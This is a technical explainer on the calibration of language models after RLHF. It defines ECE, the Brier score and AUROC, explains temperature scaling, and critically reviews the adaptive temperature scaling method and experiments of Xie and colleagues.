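# Adaptive temperature scaling and the calibration of language models after RLHF

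## What is calibration, and what does RLHF do to it?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses this distribution to select the next one. A user may also want to read these probabilities as confidence, so that a probability of 0.9 on option B of a multiple-choice question means a 90% chance that B is right.

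Whether that reading is safe depends on how developers trained the model. They start with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. It includes instruction tuning on example conversations and usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards responses that people prefer. Several research groups have found that a model's confidence is less reliable after post-training than before. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced adaptive temperature scaling (ATS) to try to correct this.

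### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the perfect case as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Discrimination is a different property: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the probability that the right one carries the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

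A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions by coin toss and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. Half its answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling which ones (AUROC 0.5). A second model also gets half the questions right, but assigns 0.99 to each right answer and 0.90 to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, yet it is poorly calibrated because the answers at 0.90 are never right. Remapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0 would completely fix the second model's calibration. No remapping can make the first model's confidence informative, because it is the same for every answer.

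The standard summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $n$ answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9 and gets 42 right, and gives 40 answers at confidence 0.6 and gets 22 right. Its accuracy is 0.70 in the upper bin, which is 0.20 below its confidence, and 0.55 in the lower bin, which is 0.05 below. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

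The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the same 100 answers it is 0.25, the same score a model would get by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. Lowering the two confidences to 0.70 and 0.55 reduces the ECE to zero, but the Brier score only falls to 0.225 and the AUROC stays at about 0.58. A model can therefore have an ECE of zero even when its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is why Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use it where the two diverge.

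### Tokens, options and meanings

A language model's confidence can be about at least three things, one of which is the next token. A model is next-token calibrated if the tokens it gives probability 0.3 come next 30% of the time. Much of this confidence concerns wording rather than fact, such as whether a sentence continues with "the" or "a".

Calibration can also be measured on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt labels the options A to D and the model answers with a letter, the answer is a single token, so the token's probability is the answer's probability. This is the easiest case to measure, and much of the early evidence comes from it.

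Calibration is hardest to measure for the meaning of a free-form answer, because the model's probability is spread over many wordings. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample 50 responses to each question and group those that mean the same thing, using a second language model where simple text matching is not enough. The semantic confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, the model's semantic confidence in Paris is 0.7. A model calibrated on tokens or letters is not necessarily calibrated in this sense.

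### Logits and a single temperature

The probabilities come from logits, raw scores of which the model computes one per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_k$ by a positive number $T$ before that step:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. At $T = 1$ nothing changes, so three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at $T = 2$, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$.

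Changing the temperature does not change which token is most probable. Dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order, and so does the softmax, because the exponential function is increasing and all the results share one denominator. Accuracy therefore does not change when the most probable option is taken as the answer. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits with this property.

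The guarantee covers the order of tokens within one prediction, but not the order of confidences across questions, which AUROC depends on. Temperature scaling can change that second order only when there are more than two options. Suppose the option probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 on one question and 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27 on another. At $T = 0.5$ the top confidences become 0.51 and 0.57, so the second question now has the higher confidence.

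Single temperature scaling fits one value of $T$ and applies it to every input. Guo and colleagues popularised it in 2017 as a way to correct overconfident image classifiers. In their tests, a 110-layer network had average confidence well above its accuracy, while an old 5-layer network matched the two closely. They fitted $T$ on held-out labelled examples by minimising cross-entropy, the average of minus the log of the probability given to the correct label. This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so an overconfident model ends up with a temperature above 1. Fitting is easy because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one example wrong. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, though they assumed that the fitting examples come from the same distribution as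 later inputs.

### Before and after post-training

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the common view that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. It cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for this.

The GPT-4 Technical Report has two reliability diagrams, which plot GPT-4's accuracy against its confidence before and after post-training. The questions are a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the confidences are the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose about tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.074. On the multiple-choice questions of a separate set of exams, the base model and the RLHF model had about the same average score, which suggests that post-training changed the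 model's confidence more than its knowledge.

The 0.074 understates GPT-4's overconfidence in its chosen answer, because the diagrams bin all four options for each question. If a model overstates the probability of its top option, it must understate the other three by the same total, so the average gap over four options is half the overstatement. By this estimate, GPT-4's confidence in its chosen answer was too high by roughly 0.15. OpenAI did not describe the subset of questions, and it compared the model only before and after post-training as a whole, so the results can't show which part of post-training worsened calibration.

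Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, had studied both kinds of model a year earlier. Their base models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tasks, provided the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. When they asked a model, without examples, whether its own free answer was true, its probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%.

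In the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues ran what they call a quick experiment on an RLHF model. Its calibration curves looked very poor, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three evaluations. They warn that more intensive RL training might distort calibration in ways that a single temperature could not correct. If their result held generally, though, using a separate temperature for every token would add little.

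In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared Meta's open model Llama-2-70B before and after RLHF. RLHF generally made its log-probabilities worse, both in ECE and as a guide to which answers to keep. They had no base versions of the closed models, so those results show how badly calibrated the finished models were, but not how RLHF had changed them. Since most closed models hid their token probabilities, they drew ten samples per question and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. They then tried a single fitted temperature, as well as verbalized confidence, where the model writes out a probability as text. In the version tabulated here, the model offers four guesses with a probability for each.

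| Model | Source of confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SciQ | ECE, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| | Samples, one temperature | 0.097 | 0.180 | 0.317 |
| | Verbalized, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | Samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| | Samples, one temperature | 0.067 | 0.165 | 0.334 |
| | Verbalized, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
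| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Samples | 0.151 | 0.266 | 0.405 |
| | Samples, one temperature | 0.124 | 0.189 | 0.361 |
| | Verbalized, four guesses | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.231 |

TriviaQA holds trivia questions, SciQ science exam questions, and TruthfulQA questions built around common misconceptions. One temperature helped in every row and finished the job in none. Part of the contrast with Kadavath and colleagues may come from the measuring: when all ten samples agree, the estimated probability is 1, and without some smoothing no temperature can bring that down. But the task differs too. These are free answers, where Kadavath and colleagues used letters. (The ECEs themselves are only roughly comparable from paper to paper. Tian and colleagues describe a version with squared gaps, Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, and Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed variant.)

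### Which kinds of training disturb the meaning of an answer

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the broadest test of calibration on free-form answers, with more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). Base models that answered directly were almost always semantically calibrated. Small ones did about as well as large ones, unlike in the multiple-choice results, where larger models were better calibrated. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

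Their explanation starts from the training loss. If a base model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its cross-entropy by shifting a little probability away from its favoured answers. Pre-training minimises that loss, so it should already have made such an easy improvement. But the model can only make this shift if it can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed. The argument also applies only to training with cross-entropy or a similar loss. Preference training has a different objective, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration there, though it doesn't rule it out. Nakkiran and colleagues proved some steps of the argument and left others as conjecture.

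Chain of thought violates the condition, because the answer to a hard problem is not settled until the reasoning is done. Base models that reasoned step by step were indeed poorly calibrated in mathematics, even without post-training, but they were unexpectedly underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. The authors would also expect base models to be poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, where the popular answer is often false, yet Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on the same dataset with lettered options. The claim that base models are calibrated is therefore about direct answers to ordinary questions, or about lettered options in a suitable format, and any drop in calibration after RLHF is relative to that baseline.

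To separate the effects of each post-training stage, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related models: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and a version with direct preference optimization (DPO) on top. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reinforcement-learning step. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the explanation well, since supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss and DPO drops it. However, the comparison covers only one family of 7-billion-parameter models, and DPO is related to RLHF but is not the same procedure. The results in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) fit the explanation less well. A model with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had a lower ECE on TriviaQA than its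 base model (0.12 against 0.146), while two models with supervised fine-tuning alone had higher ECEs than their counterparts.

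## How does adaptive temperature scaling work?

### Why one temperature may not be enough

In the results so far, one fitted temperature largely fixed an RLHF model's calibration on lettered options but left free answers overconfident. Xie and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit this overconfidence. Tokens that carry an answer or a fact make up only a small part of ordinary text, so a temperature fitted to all tokens mostly fits the others. In "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra", a reader wants to know how far to trust "Canberra", but each of the other eight words counts as much in the average loss. They add that after RLHF, how miscalibrated the model is depends largely on the type of token.

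This is a matter of degree, because a few very overconfident tokens can add a lot to the loss and raise a shared temperature. Xie and colleagues don't report how much the best temperature differs between kinds of token, which would settle how much using a single temperature hurts calibration.

Earlier methods also varied the temperature. Joy, Pinto and colleagues predicted a separate temperature for each input in image classification (*Sample-Dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*). Kumar and Sarawagi (2019) varied it from token to token in machine translation (*Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*). They tested six translation models and found that calibration was worst at the token that marks the end of a sequence. One English-to-German model was right only 60% of the time when it gave that token a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95.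 Calibration also tended to be worse where the model's attention, the weights it places on the source words, was widely spread.

Kumar and Sarawagi built their correction from these signals. It lowers the probability of the end token while much of the source sentence is still uncovered, then computes a temperature from the spread of the attention and the token's own log-probability. On most models, this improved calibration only slightly more than a single temperature did. For English to Vietnamese, it cut ECE from 9.8% to 3.5%, while a single temperature cut it to 3.8%. On one model, the single temperature was marginally better. The gain was larger on the only Transformer tested, the architecture behind today's language models, where the variable temperature cut ECE from 2.9% to 1.7% and the single one raised it to 5.4%.

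Xie and colleagues also considered matrix and vector scaling, which are more flexible than a single temperature. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a full matrix, which has about a billion entries for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal, with one weight and one offset per vocabulary token, but they found it prone to overfitting, and it can change which token is most likely. A single temperature is the only linear rescaling that never changes the most likely token, so a more flexible method that also preserves it has to be nonlinear. Mattei and Loureiro describe a simple method of this kind, in which a neural network outputs the temperature.

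### From hidden state to temperature

ATS starts from a finished chat model and leaves it unchanged. In one note, Xie and colleagues refer loosely to fine-tuning the language model, but in their formulas only the added network has trainable parameters. ATS makes the following calculation at each position in the text.

1. The language model reads the text so far and computes its last hidden state, the vector of numbers from which it then computes the logits.
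2. A small added network, the calibration head, takes the hidden states as input. The head is one transformer layer of the same design as the layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. It can draw on the hidden states of earlier positions as well as the current one.
3. The head outputs a single number $\tau$ for the position.
4. ATS multiplies every logit at that position by $e^\tau$, and the softmax turns the results into probabilities.

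Xie and colleagues use hidden states as the input because logits, one per vocabulary token, were inefficient and worked less well. The exponential ensures that the multiplier is positive for any output of the head.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by $T$ and ATS multiplies them by $e^\tau$, so $T = e^{-\tau}$. The notation can mislead because a higher $\tau$ means a lower temperature. At $\tau = 0$ the logits are unchanged, and a negative $\tau$ lowers confidence. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) restates the method with the inverse written out.

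Suppose three tokens have logits 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the head outputs $\tau = -0.69$, the multiplier $e^\tau$ is 0.5, which corresponds to a temperature of 2. The logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token is considerably less probable than before but still ranks first. The head may output a quite different $\tau$ at the next position.

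All candidates at one position share the same multiplier. Kumar and Sarawagi's temperature also depended on each candidate's own log-probability, so their method did not guarantee that the candidates would stay in the same order.

### What stays the same and what can change

ATS does not change the order of tokens by probability at any position, so it cannot change a multiple-choice answer when the model picks the most probable letter. It also cannot change text produced by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The first token stays the same, so the model computes the same logits for the second, and so on to the end.

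Sampling from the rescaled probabilities changes the text a model produces, and may make it worse. In the example above, the model would pick the top token 87% of the time before ATS and 67% after. Xie and colleagues avoid this in their tests by sampling from the original model and using the rescaled probabilities only to measure confidence.

The ranking of whole answers can also change, even if the order of the options at each position stays the same. Kumar and Sarawagi give an example with two candidate translations. A model gives "It's" a probability of 0.4 and "That's" a probability of 0.6. It then gives "ok" 0.91 after "It's", and "awesome" 0.6 after "That's". Multiplying these gives 0.364 for "It's ok" and 0.36 for "That's awesome". If recalibration moves the first pair to 0.3 and 0.7, the products become 0.273 and 0.42, so "That's awesome" now ranks first. This is an improvement because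 "That's awesome" is the correct translation, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a change in ranking will be an improvement.

Lowering confidence at every token doesn't guarantee more uncertainty about the text as a whole. Mattei and Loureiro show this with a toy model that generates two binary tokens. After the slightly more likely first token, the second is close to a coin toss; after the other, it is nearly certain. Raising the temperature makes the predictable branch more likely, and over part of the temperature range this outweighs the added randomness at each step, so overall uncertainty falls. Their example uses one shared temperature, but ATS also works token by token, and nothing in the method prevents the same effect.

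ATS can also reorder confidences across questions, which a single temperature cannot do when each question has only two options. Suppose the top option leads by 3 logits on one such question and by 2 on another, giving confidences of 0.95 and 0.88. If the head multiplies the first lead by 0.3 and leaves the second unchanged, the confidences become 0.71 and 0.88. ATS could therefore raise AUROC if the head identifies likely mistakes correctly, and lower it if the head misidentifies them.

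### The selective smoothing loss

To train the head, Xie and colleagues replace plain cross-entropy with a loss that treats right and wrong predictions differently. Let $q$ be the rescaled probabilities, $y$ the token that actually comes next in the training text, $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary and $\alpha$ a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\,\log q_y & \text{if the top token is } y \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{|V|} \log q_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

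When the top token is correct, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, which encourages more confidence. When the top token is wrong, the target is a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, which encourages less confidence. The head can't lower the loss by changing which token ranks first, because its output never affects the order of the tokens.

Xie and colleagues took the idea from Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), who wanted classifiers that abstain when they are likely to be wrong. In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, they collect the held-out examples that a trained classifier gets wrong, then continue training it with a uniform target on those examples and the usual target on the rest. They prove that, at the optimum, the classifier's confidence is a lower bound on the true confidence. A lower bound is enough for deciding when to abstain, and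 they say they are not aiming for perfect calibration. ATS uses the same kind of target for calibration, where confidence that is too low is also an error.

Plain cross-entropy can reward extra confidence in a wrong token. Suppose the top token has probability 0.40 and is wrong, the right token has 0.35, and 25 others have 0.01 each. Halving the temperature raises the right token to 0.43, so the cross-entropy falls, but the wrong token rises to 0.56. Xie and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why cross-entropy did worse in their tests. With the uniform target, an example the model gets wrong always pushes confidence down. But examples it gets right in similar contexts push confidence up through the same head, so the outcome depends on the balance between them.

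#### What confidence does the loss aim at?

Xie and colleagues don't derive where that balance lies, so the derivation here is this reference's own. Take a group of contexts that the head cannot tell apart, with the same logits, and suppose the top token is right in a share $p$ of them. Call the top token number 1. The expected loss is

$$-(1-\alpha)\,p\,\log q_1 \;-\; \frac{\alpha(1-p)}{|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|V|} \log q_i .$$

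If the probabilities could take any values, this weighted sum would be smallest when each $q_i$ is proportional to the total weight on its logarithm. The top token's weight is $(1-\alpha)p$ plus a term divided by $|V|$, which is negligible for a large vocabulary. All the weights together come to $(1-\alpha)p + \alpha(1-p)$. The unrestricted optimum is therefore

$$q_1^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,p}{(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p)} .$$

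At $\alpha = 0.5$, the value in Xie and colleagues' main experiments, the optimum is $p$, so the loss favors calibrated confidence in the top token. Other values of $\alpha$ move the optimum away from $p$. For a top token that is right 60% of the time, the optimum is 0.93 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.60 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.50 at $\alpha = 0.6$. The optimal odds are the true odds multiplied by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so $\alpha$ controls the overall level of confidence.

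But the head can't choose any probabilities it likes. It has one multiplier per position, and no single multiplier can flatten the remaining tokens evenly unless their logits are already equal. To see what this does, write $\beta$ for $e^\tau$. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the derivative of the log of the softmax denominator with respect to $\beta$ is the average logit under the rescaled probabilities. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero then gives

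$$q_1 z_1 + (1-q_1)\,m = q_1^* z_1 + (1-q_1^*)\,\bar z ,$$

where $z_1$ is the top logit, $\bar z$ is the plain average of the other logits, and $m$ is their average weighted by the rescaled probabilities. The softmax favours higher logits, so $m$ is at least $\bar z$. If $q_1$ were above $q_1^*$, the left side would be larger than the right. The confidence that ATS can reach therefore lies at or below the unrestricted optimum.

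The confidence that temperature scaling produces can be far from the unrestricted optimum. Suppose the top token has logit 20, one rival has 18, and 10,000 other tokens have 0. The model starts with a confidence of 0.88 in the top token, which is right only 60% of the time. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the unrestricted optimum for the top token is 0.60, but the best single multiplier on the logits, about 0.47, gives the top token 0.44, the rival 0.17, and the rest of the vocabulary 0.38 in total. The uniform target spreads probability over thousands of irrelevant tokens, and raising the temperature enough to give them that probability also makes the rival more likely.

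Cross-entropy makes the opposite error. If the rival is right whenever the top token is wrong, the best multiplier under cross-entropy is about 0.65, which gives the top token a confidence of 0.77, so neither loss gives the correct 0.60. The result also depends on which tokens count as alternatives. If the two leading tokens were the only options on a multiple-choice question, and only their probabilities counted, the 0.44 would become 0.72. The same temperature would then be too cautious over the vocabulary and too confident over the options.

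### Training and cost

Xie and colleagues train the head on Alpaca GPT-4, a general set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. They go through it twice, in batches of eight examples. Because the set is so broad, the head should not need to be fitted separately for each task, which they see as one of the method's main advantages.

In this set-up, a prediction is right if it matches the next token of GPT-4's answer, which is a narrower standard than truth. If the chat model favours "Canberra is" where GPT-4 wrote "The capital", the loss treats this as a mistake, although both sentences may be correct. Much of what the head learns is therefore where wording is predictable, and how well this carries over to facts has to be tested. Xie and colleagues moved away from a single temperature because filler words are so common, but Lamb and colleagues argue that this abundance gives a large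 head something easy to overfit.

The ATS head is trained without the probabilities the model had before post-training, so it fits new confidences to new data rather than recovering the old ones. Xie and colleagues make no assumption about how the model was trained, and the same head could be fitted to a base model, though they find ATS most useful after RLHF.

Xie and colleagues report that training the head for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model takes about six hours on one L40, a data-centre graphics card. The head adds one layer to the model's 32, or roughly 200 million parameters, whereas single temperature scaling fits one number. A forward pass (one run of the model over a text) takes 1.12 seconds with the head and 1.04 without it, an increase of about 8%. An extra layer should add only about 3%, and Xie and colleagues expect better-optimised code to remove some of the difference.

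## What did the original experiments show, and what did they leave untested?

### Models, benchmarks and measures

Xie and colleagues tested ATS on three open chat models from 2023: Llama-2-7b-Chat, Llama-2-13b-Chat and Qwen-7b-Chat. They measured calibration on MMLU, pooling the questions from all 57 subjects, and on free-form answers to TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They trained the ATS head on Alpaca GPT-4, an instruction dataset unrelated to any of these benchmarks.

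The ATS paper describes its models as post-RLHF. This is right for the Llama models, which had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, with over a million human annotations, according to *IterAlign* (2024). It is probably wrong for Qwen-7b-Chat. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes Qwen-Chat from an improved version called Qwen-Chat-RLHF. Its human evaluation used both versions of the 14-billion-parameter model but only the supervised version of the smaller one. In late 2023, the README for Qwen's public code still described RLHF as "not released yet". The public Qwen-7b-Chat therefore almost certainly had only supervised fine-tuning, so its results are about overconfidence in a chat model and can't show that ATS repairs damage from RLHF.

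On MMLU, Xie and colleagues apply the softmax only to the rescaled logits of the answer letters, so the options' probabilities sum to 1. For a free-form answer, they sample one response from the original model, compute the rescaled probability of each token in it, and average these probabilities.

This average is a poor measure of confidence in a fact when the response is long. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is the city of Sydney" and gives each of the first eight words a probability of 0.98 and "Sydney" 0.40. The average is 0.92. If ATS correctly lowers "Sydney" to 0.10, the average only falls to 0.88. Xie and colleagues introduced ATS because ordinary words dominate the fitting of a shared temperature, but they also dominate this average. Xie and colleagues don't report how long the responses were or how they judged whether a free-form answer was right.

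The original experiments compared ATS with no calibration and with three other methods: single temperature scaling, vector scaling and scaling binning. Scaling binning fits a smooth correction and then replaces each corrected confidence with the average for its bin. The three other methods minimise cross-entropy on the instruction data, while ATS uses the selective smoothing loss. The main comparison therefore changes both the number of temperatures and the loss.

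### How much did calibration improve?

The table gives the ECE, which Xie and colleagues computed with 15 bins.

| Model | Benchmark | No calibration | Single temperature | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
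| | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

ATS has the lowest ECE in every row. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, it cuts the ECE left after single-temperature scaling by roughly half or more. The other two methods mostly help little, and vector scaling raises the 7B Llama model's ECE on MMLU to 0.324.

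TriviaQA is the exception. Vector scaling gave Qwen an ECE of 0.252 there, marginally better than 0.254 with ATS. An ECE of 0.254 is a large error, and the uncorrected model was hardly worse, though Xie and colleagues comment that ATS made Qwen slightly underconfident compared with vector scaling. For the 13B Llama model, ATS and a single temperature had nearly the same ECE, but the single temperature lowered the Brier score to 0.185, while ATS left it at 0.200, the same as without calibration.

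Xie and colleagues report in the abstract that ATS improves on earlier methods by "over 10-50%". In the results section, they apply this range to both ECE and Brier score for the two 7B models, compared with the next best method. In that comparison, the change in ECE ranges from a slight increase (Qwen on TriviaQA) to a 63% reduction (Llama on TriviaQA), and Brier score falls by 2% to 43%. Only six of the twelve results are reductions of between 10% and 50%. The stated range is too low for Llama's ECE and too high for the Brier scores on TriviaQA.

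A large relative improvement can also leave a model badly overconfident. Llama-2-7b-Chat got 32% of its TruthfulQA answers right. If all of its calibration error was overconfidence, adaptive temperature scaling lowered its average confidence from about 0.83 to about 0.52. Unless the responses were very short, a drop that large in average token confidence means the method lowered confidence in much of the wording as well as in the false claims. Xie and colleagues show sample answers in which confidence falls noticeably on the inaccurate words, but they don't count how often this happens.

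### Does confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

Xie and colleagues report no AUROC or other direct measure of discrimination. Their Brier scores give some indirect evidence, because the score splits into parts, as Lamb and colleagues set out:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} + \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution}$$

The calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and the actual chance of being right. Uncertainty is accuracy times (1 − accuracy), so it is the same for all methods with the same accuracy. Resolution is higher when accuracy varies more across confidence levels, so it is closely related to discrimination.

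Uncertainty is also a useful baseline, because it is the Brier score of a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. That confidence gives no information about which answers are right. On MMLU, ATS beats this baseline for all three models. The 7B Llama model scores 0.227 with ATS and 0.295 with a single temperature, against a baseline of 0.249. On TruthfulQA, ATS is worse than the baseline for all three, and the same Llama model scores 0.264 against a baseline of 0.218. On TriviaQA, ATS beats the baseline for both Llama models but not for Qwen. Qwen's score of 0.303 is also worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving a confidence of 0.5, which requires no knowledge of its accuracy. The uncertainty baseline is a little unfair to ATS, because it requires knowing the model's accuracy on the task, while ATS uses no labelled examples from the task.

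The split also allows a rough estimate of resolution. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is about equal in every bin, the calibration error is the square of the ECE. For the 13B Llama model on TriviaQA, the calibration error is then about 0.004 with either method, and uncertainty is 0.218. Resolution is therefore 0.004 + 0.218 − 0.185 = 0.037 with a single temperature and 0.004 + 0.218 − 0.200 = 0.022 with ATS. For the 7B Llama model, the estimate falls from 0.053 with a single temperature to 0.029 with ATS. So on TriviaQA, ATS seems to have moved the Llama models' confidence closer to their accuracy while making it less informative about individual answers.

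On MMLU, the estimate instead rises from 0.027 to 0.038 for the 7B Llama model and from 0.039 to 0.057 for Qwen, and it hardly changes for the 13B model. The head may therefore be identifying likely mistakes on multiple-choice questions. These estimates could be far off if the gaps differ a lot between bins. Reporting AUROC would have shown directly whether the head identifies likely mistakes.

### What produces the gain?

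Xie and colleagues varied the loss and the head separately, but only on MMLU, and the figures match those for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Label smoothing, one of the alternatives they tested, mixes a little of the uniform target into every example, whether the model's top token is right or wrong. They tried several amounts of smoothing, and 0.3 worked best.

| What rescales the logits | Loss | ECE | Brier score |
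|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0.298 | 0.313 |
| Single temperature | Cross-entropy | 0.270 | 0.295 |
| Transformer head | Cross-entropy | 0.226 | 0.269 |
| Transformer head | Label smoothing | 0.149 | 0.236 |
| Transformer head | Selective smoothing | 0.125 | 0.227 |
| Small neural network (MLP) head | Selective smoothing | 0.132 | 0.230 |
| Linear head | Selective smoothing | 0.140 | 0.233 |
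| Single temperature | Selective smoothing | not run | not run |

Going from a single temperature to full ATS cuts the ECE by 0.145. Replacing the single temperature with the transformer head, while keeping cross-entropy, accounts for 0.044 of that. Changing the loss accounts for the other 0.101, or about 70%. Plain label smoothing achieves most of that 0.101 reduction, which suggests that lowering confidence in general matters more than selecting where to lower it.

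The size of the head matters little. A linear head, which computes the temperature as a weighted sum of the about 4,000 numbers in the current hidden state, lowers the ECE by 0.130, compared with 0.145 for the far larger transformer layer.

The results table omits an important comparison, a single temperature trained with selective smoothing. This would show how much of the gain requires a temperature that varies from token to token. A single temperature might come close to ATS on ECE, since it can lower confidence on every token. It would probably improve the Brier score less than ATS does if the ATS head identifies likely mistakes on MMLU. Lamb and colleagues later tuned the loss separately for each method, though on a different task.

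The single temperature may also have been poorly fitted. A temperature of 2.5 was enough for Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model, but here a single temperature barely helped the 7B Llama model on MMLU. Xie and colleagues fitted theirs to instruction text, and the best temperature for that text may not be the best for exam questions. The fitting may also have stopped too early. They list one set of training settings for their calibration methods, with a learning rate that starts at 0.00005 and decays. Alpaca GPT-4 has about 52,000 examples, so two passes in batches of eight make roughly 13,000 steps. Their optimiser, AdamW, usually changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. If the same settings applied to the single temperature, and it started at 1, it could have reached only about 1.3, well short of 2.5. Xie and colleagues don't report the fitted value, which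 would show whether this happened.

They also looked at results on the test benchmarks when discussing the loss weight $\alpha$. On MMLU, ECE fell steadily from 0.197 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 0.125 at 0.5 and 0.113 at 0.6. They used 0.5 in the main experiments, saying that 0.6 began to do worse on TriviaQA, and tried nothing higher because the model was starting to become underconfident. They mention no separate validation set for this choice. The choice of $\alpha$ can't explain the advantage of ATS on MMLU, where every value they tried beat the single temperature. It could matter more on TriviaQA, where the advantage is sometimes very small and they give no figures for other values of $\alpha$.

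### The missing base models

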